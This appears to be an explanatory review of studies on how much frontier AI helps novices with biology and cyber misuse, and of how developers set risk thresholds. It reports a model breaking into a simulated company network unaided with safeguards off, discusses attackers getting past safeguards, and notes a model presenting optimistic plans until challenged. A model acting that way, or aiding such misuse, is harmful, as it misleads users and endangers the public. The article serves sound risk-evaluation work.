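| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

On the core set, the trial's main measure, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the internet group's rate without AI was typical, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to 17%.

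The secondary results lean towards a benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is less reliable than the main comparison. The significant result for growing cells is also less reliable, because it excludes people who missed sessions after being assigned to a group. It came from a one-sided test, which checked only for a benefit from AI.

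The paper reports that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, counts 16 of 17. Either figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five, so an early lead carries over to later steps.

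A chatbot cannot do the laboratory work itself, so the trial has no model-alone score for these tasks and cannot measure an interaction gap. It does show that models' high scores on biology questions did not lead to a large gain in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

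The models were also part of the problem. In the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right ones about as often. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Novices gained much more in a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

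Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, between three and four times as high. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores may overstate how well novices with AI perform relative to experts.

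The models often scored even higher on their own. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for the novices who used them, an interaction gap of about 24 points. The gap was about 18 points on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research. On a test about human pathogens, the assisted novices matched the average model (41.3% and 41.1%). They scored higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions (27.8% and 21.1%), but a few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have raised their scores.

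Only ten participants, none with a scientific or technical background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, so a typical novice might gain less. Participants could also switch between models, so the gaps do not describe any single model.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Answering a question about an experiment that has gone wrong takes knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, but doing the experiment also takes practice. Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from finding information. On one long virology task, where everyone received the key research paper, people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that was not significant. This is weak evidence, though, because part of the instructions for that task was missing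 by mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that non-experts are almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which cites the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than experts with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed.

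The finding about laboratory tasks comes from people who had AI help, but some novices also succeed without it. More than half of the internet group in the Cambridge trial managed to grow cells. The finding about plans compares people with and without AI, but only on what they wrote. A feasible plan is a necessary step, and Hong and colleagues found that people with AI tended to get further through the early steps even when they did not finish.

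### Why a small gain does not show that a model is safe

The novices in Cambridge gained little, but this does not show that the models are safe, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a dangerous gain. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people than expected completed the core tasks. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise that rate to about 12%.

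Much smaller increases could matter when the harm is catastrophic. The expected number of extra successes is:

Extra successes = number of attempts × uplift

Over 1,000 attempts, an uplift of one percentage point would mean ten more successes. A trial would need about 10,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. No laboratory trial will be that large, so a safety claim has to rest on the largest uplift that is plausible given the evidence, and on whether that uplift would be tolerable.

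Making a weapon requires much more than completing the core tasks. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers would succeed, with or without AI.

The models are also old. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. On the test about human pathogens, the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% in 2026, excluding questions it refused. This improvement makes it unsafe to assume that the 2025 result still holds. It does not prove that novices would now do better in a laboratory, because the trial gave reason to doubt that higher test scores lead to better laboratory work.

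Trials with people will usually lag behind the models. The paper on the Cambridge trial came out six months after the trial ended. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a cybersecurity trial, commissioned by the AI Security Institute, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

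A determined attacker could also practise for longer than the 156 hours available in Cambridge. The extra time could increase the effect of AI if people with a model make faster progress and eventually finish, or reduce it if people without one catch up. The trial's results on speed fit either possibility. More practice with the models might also help, although participants with AI rated the AI less helpful in week 8 than in week 2.

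The participants were novices by design, but more skilled people may be the greater danger. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong focus for risks to humanity as a whole. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though the company did not place the model above its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

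A user's skill affects how much of a model's bad advice goes uncorrected. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's science fellows, who also tested the model, found they needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

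An exercise in the same card removed part of this difficulty by pairing five biologists with people expert at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams whose biologists specialised in plant disease scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the other three. With only five teams, and none working without AI, the exercise cannot measure uplift. It does suggest that help in using the model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, which the Cambridge trial could not have shown.

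Better guidance from models could also reduce the protection that an attacker's lack of skill now provides. A model that prompts users for missing facts, explains each step clearly and detects mistakes in a photo would help a patient or a phone owner more, but it would also help someone with bad intentions. Developers are trying to close the interaction gap for their customers, so they cannot count on it to stop attackers.

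Developers can try to close the gap selectively. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If such safeguards work, ordinary users get the better guidance and attackers do not. The safety claim then depends on how well the safeguards work, which a trial of novices using models without them cannot establish.

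### Models that act without a skilled user

The user's skill hardly matters if a model can carry out the whole task. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into the range, a simulated company network, without help in every completed run. The runs had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

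If a model can carry out a task itself, a person who wants to misuse it needs only to state a goal and get past its safeguards. The model's score when tested alone is therefore the relevant one, and a trial that found little benefit for novices who carried out each step themselves would not be reassuring.

OpenAI's rules take the human's role into account. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level. In biology, the "High" level concerns meaningful help to novices, so the evidence should include tests with novices.

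### How developers set risk thresholds

Developers rely on several kinds of evidence because each covers something the others miss. They can run question sets on every version of a model, while trials include people. But researchers cannot ethically ask anyone to make a real weapon, so even in a trial, participants have to work with a harmless substitute or write a plan.

Human trials were uncommon until recently. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial with groups this small can detect only very large differences.

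For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four sets of questions to judge whether the model could help novices with laboratory work:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
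| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI therefore treats the model as "High" as a precaution, and says further laboratory trials may change this conclusion. OpenAI also drew on expert testing and earlier laboratory studies, but its explanation relies mostly on the question sets.

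A trial could justify a lower rating if it were large enough, used the current model and included people who were good at getting help from it. The Cambridge trial would not qualify. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Anthropic gives human evaluations a larger role in its published reasoning. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered two human uplift trials, one on virology methods and one on catastrophic biological scenarios, alongside the automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again combined automated tests with exercises involving people.

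Anthropic applied two thresholds to Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known biological or chemical weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, but treated the model as if it does. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, citing the model's weak ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Biology experts had given the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time but fell short of a knowledgeable specialist.

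Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. Both policies are reasonable for choosing safeguards, but they leave the public with less evidence about how much novices gain from current models. That evidence would be useful if the safeguards failed or another developer released a similar model without them.

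*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to expand its evaluations with people and to commission independent risk assessments. Independent trials would be especially useful near the higher threshold, where Anthropic's conclusion depends on how well experts can work with a model that makes serious mistakes.

### A cautious guide to misuse

When nobody has tested a current model with people, its model-alone score is a sensible, cautious guide to misuse but a poor guide to helpfulness, because the more harmful mistake is different in each case. If a developer overestimates what an attacker could get from a model, it may add unnecessary safeguards, but if it underestimates this, many people could die. With a medical chatbot, the more dangerous mistake is to assume that patients will get all the information the model can provide.

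OpenAI counts a refusal as a right answer, which makes sense when estimating what an attacker might obtain by getting past the safeguards. The same scoring would make a medical chatbot look more helpful than it is, because a patient gets no answer when the model refuses.

The model-alone score is not a strict upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The novices on Humanity's Last Exam scored above the best model, and skilled people can correct a model's mistakes. A more cautious estimate would take the higher of the scores from the model alone and from capable people using it, both with safeguards off. Neither score is a probability of disaster, since a score of 58% on virology questions does not measure whether an attacker could obtain materials or avoid detection.

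Caution can also slow legitimate research, because safeguards that block dangerous requests can block scientists' requests too, and scientists may have to apply for access to a model that could speed up their work. Question sets also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the "High" level because they may be saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from the next. Once a model has passed every threshold based on such questions, a higher score for its successor will not show whether novices can do more with the newer model.
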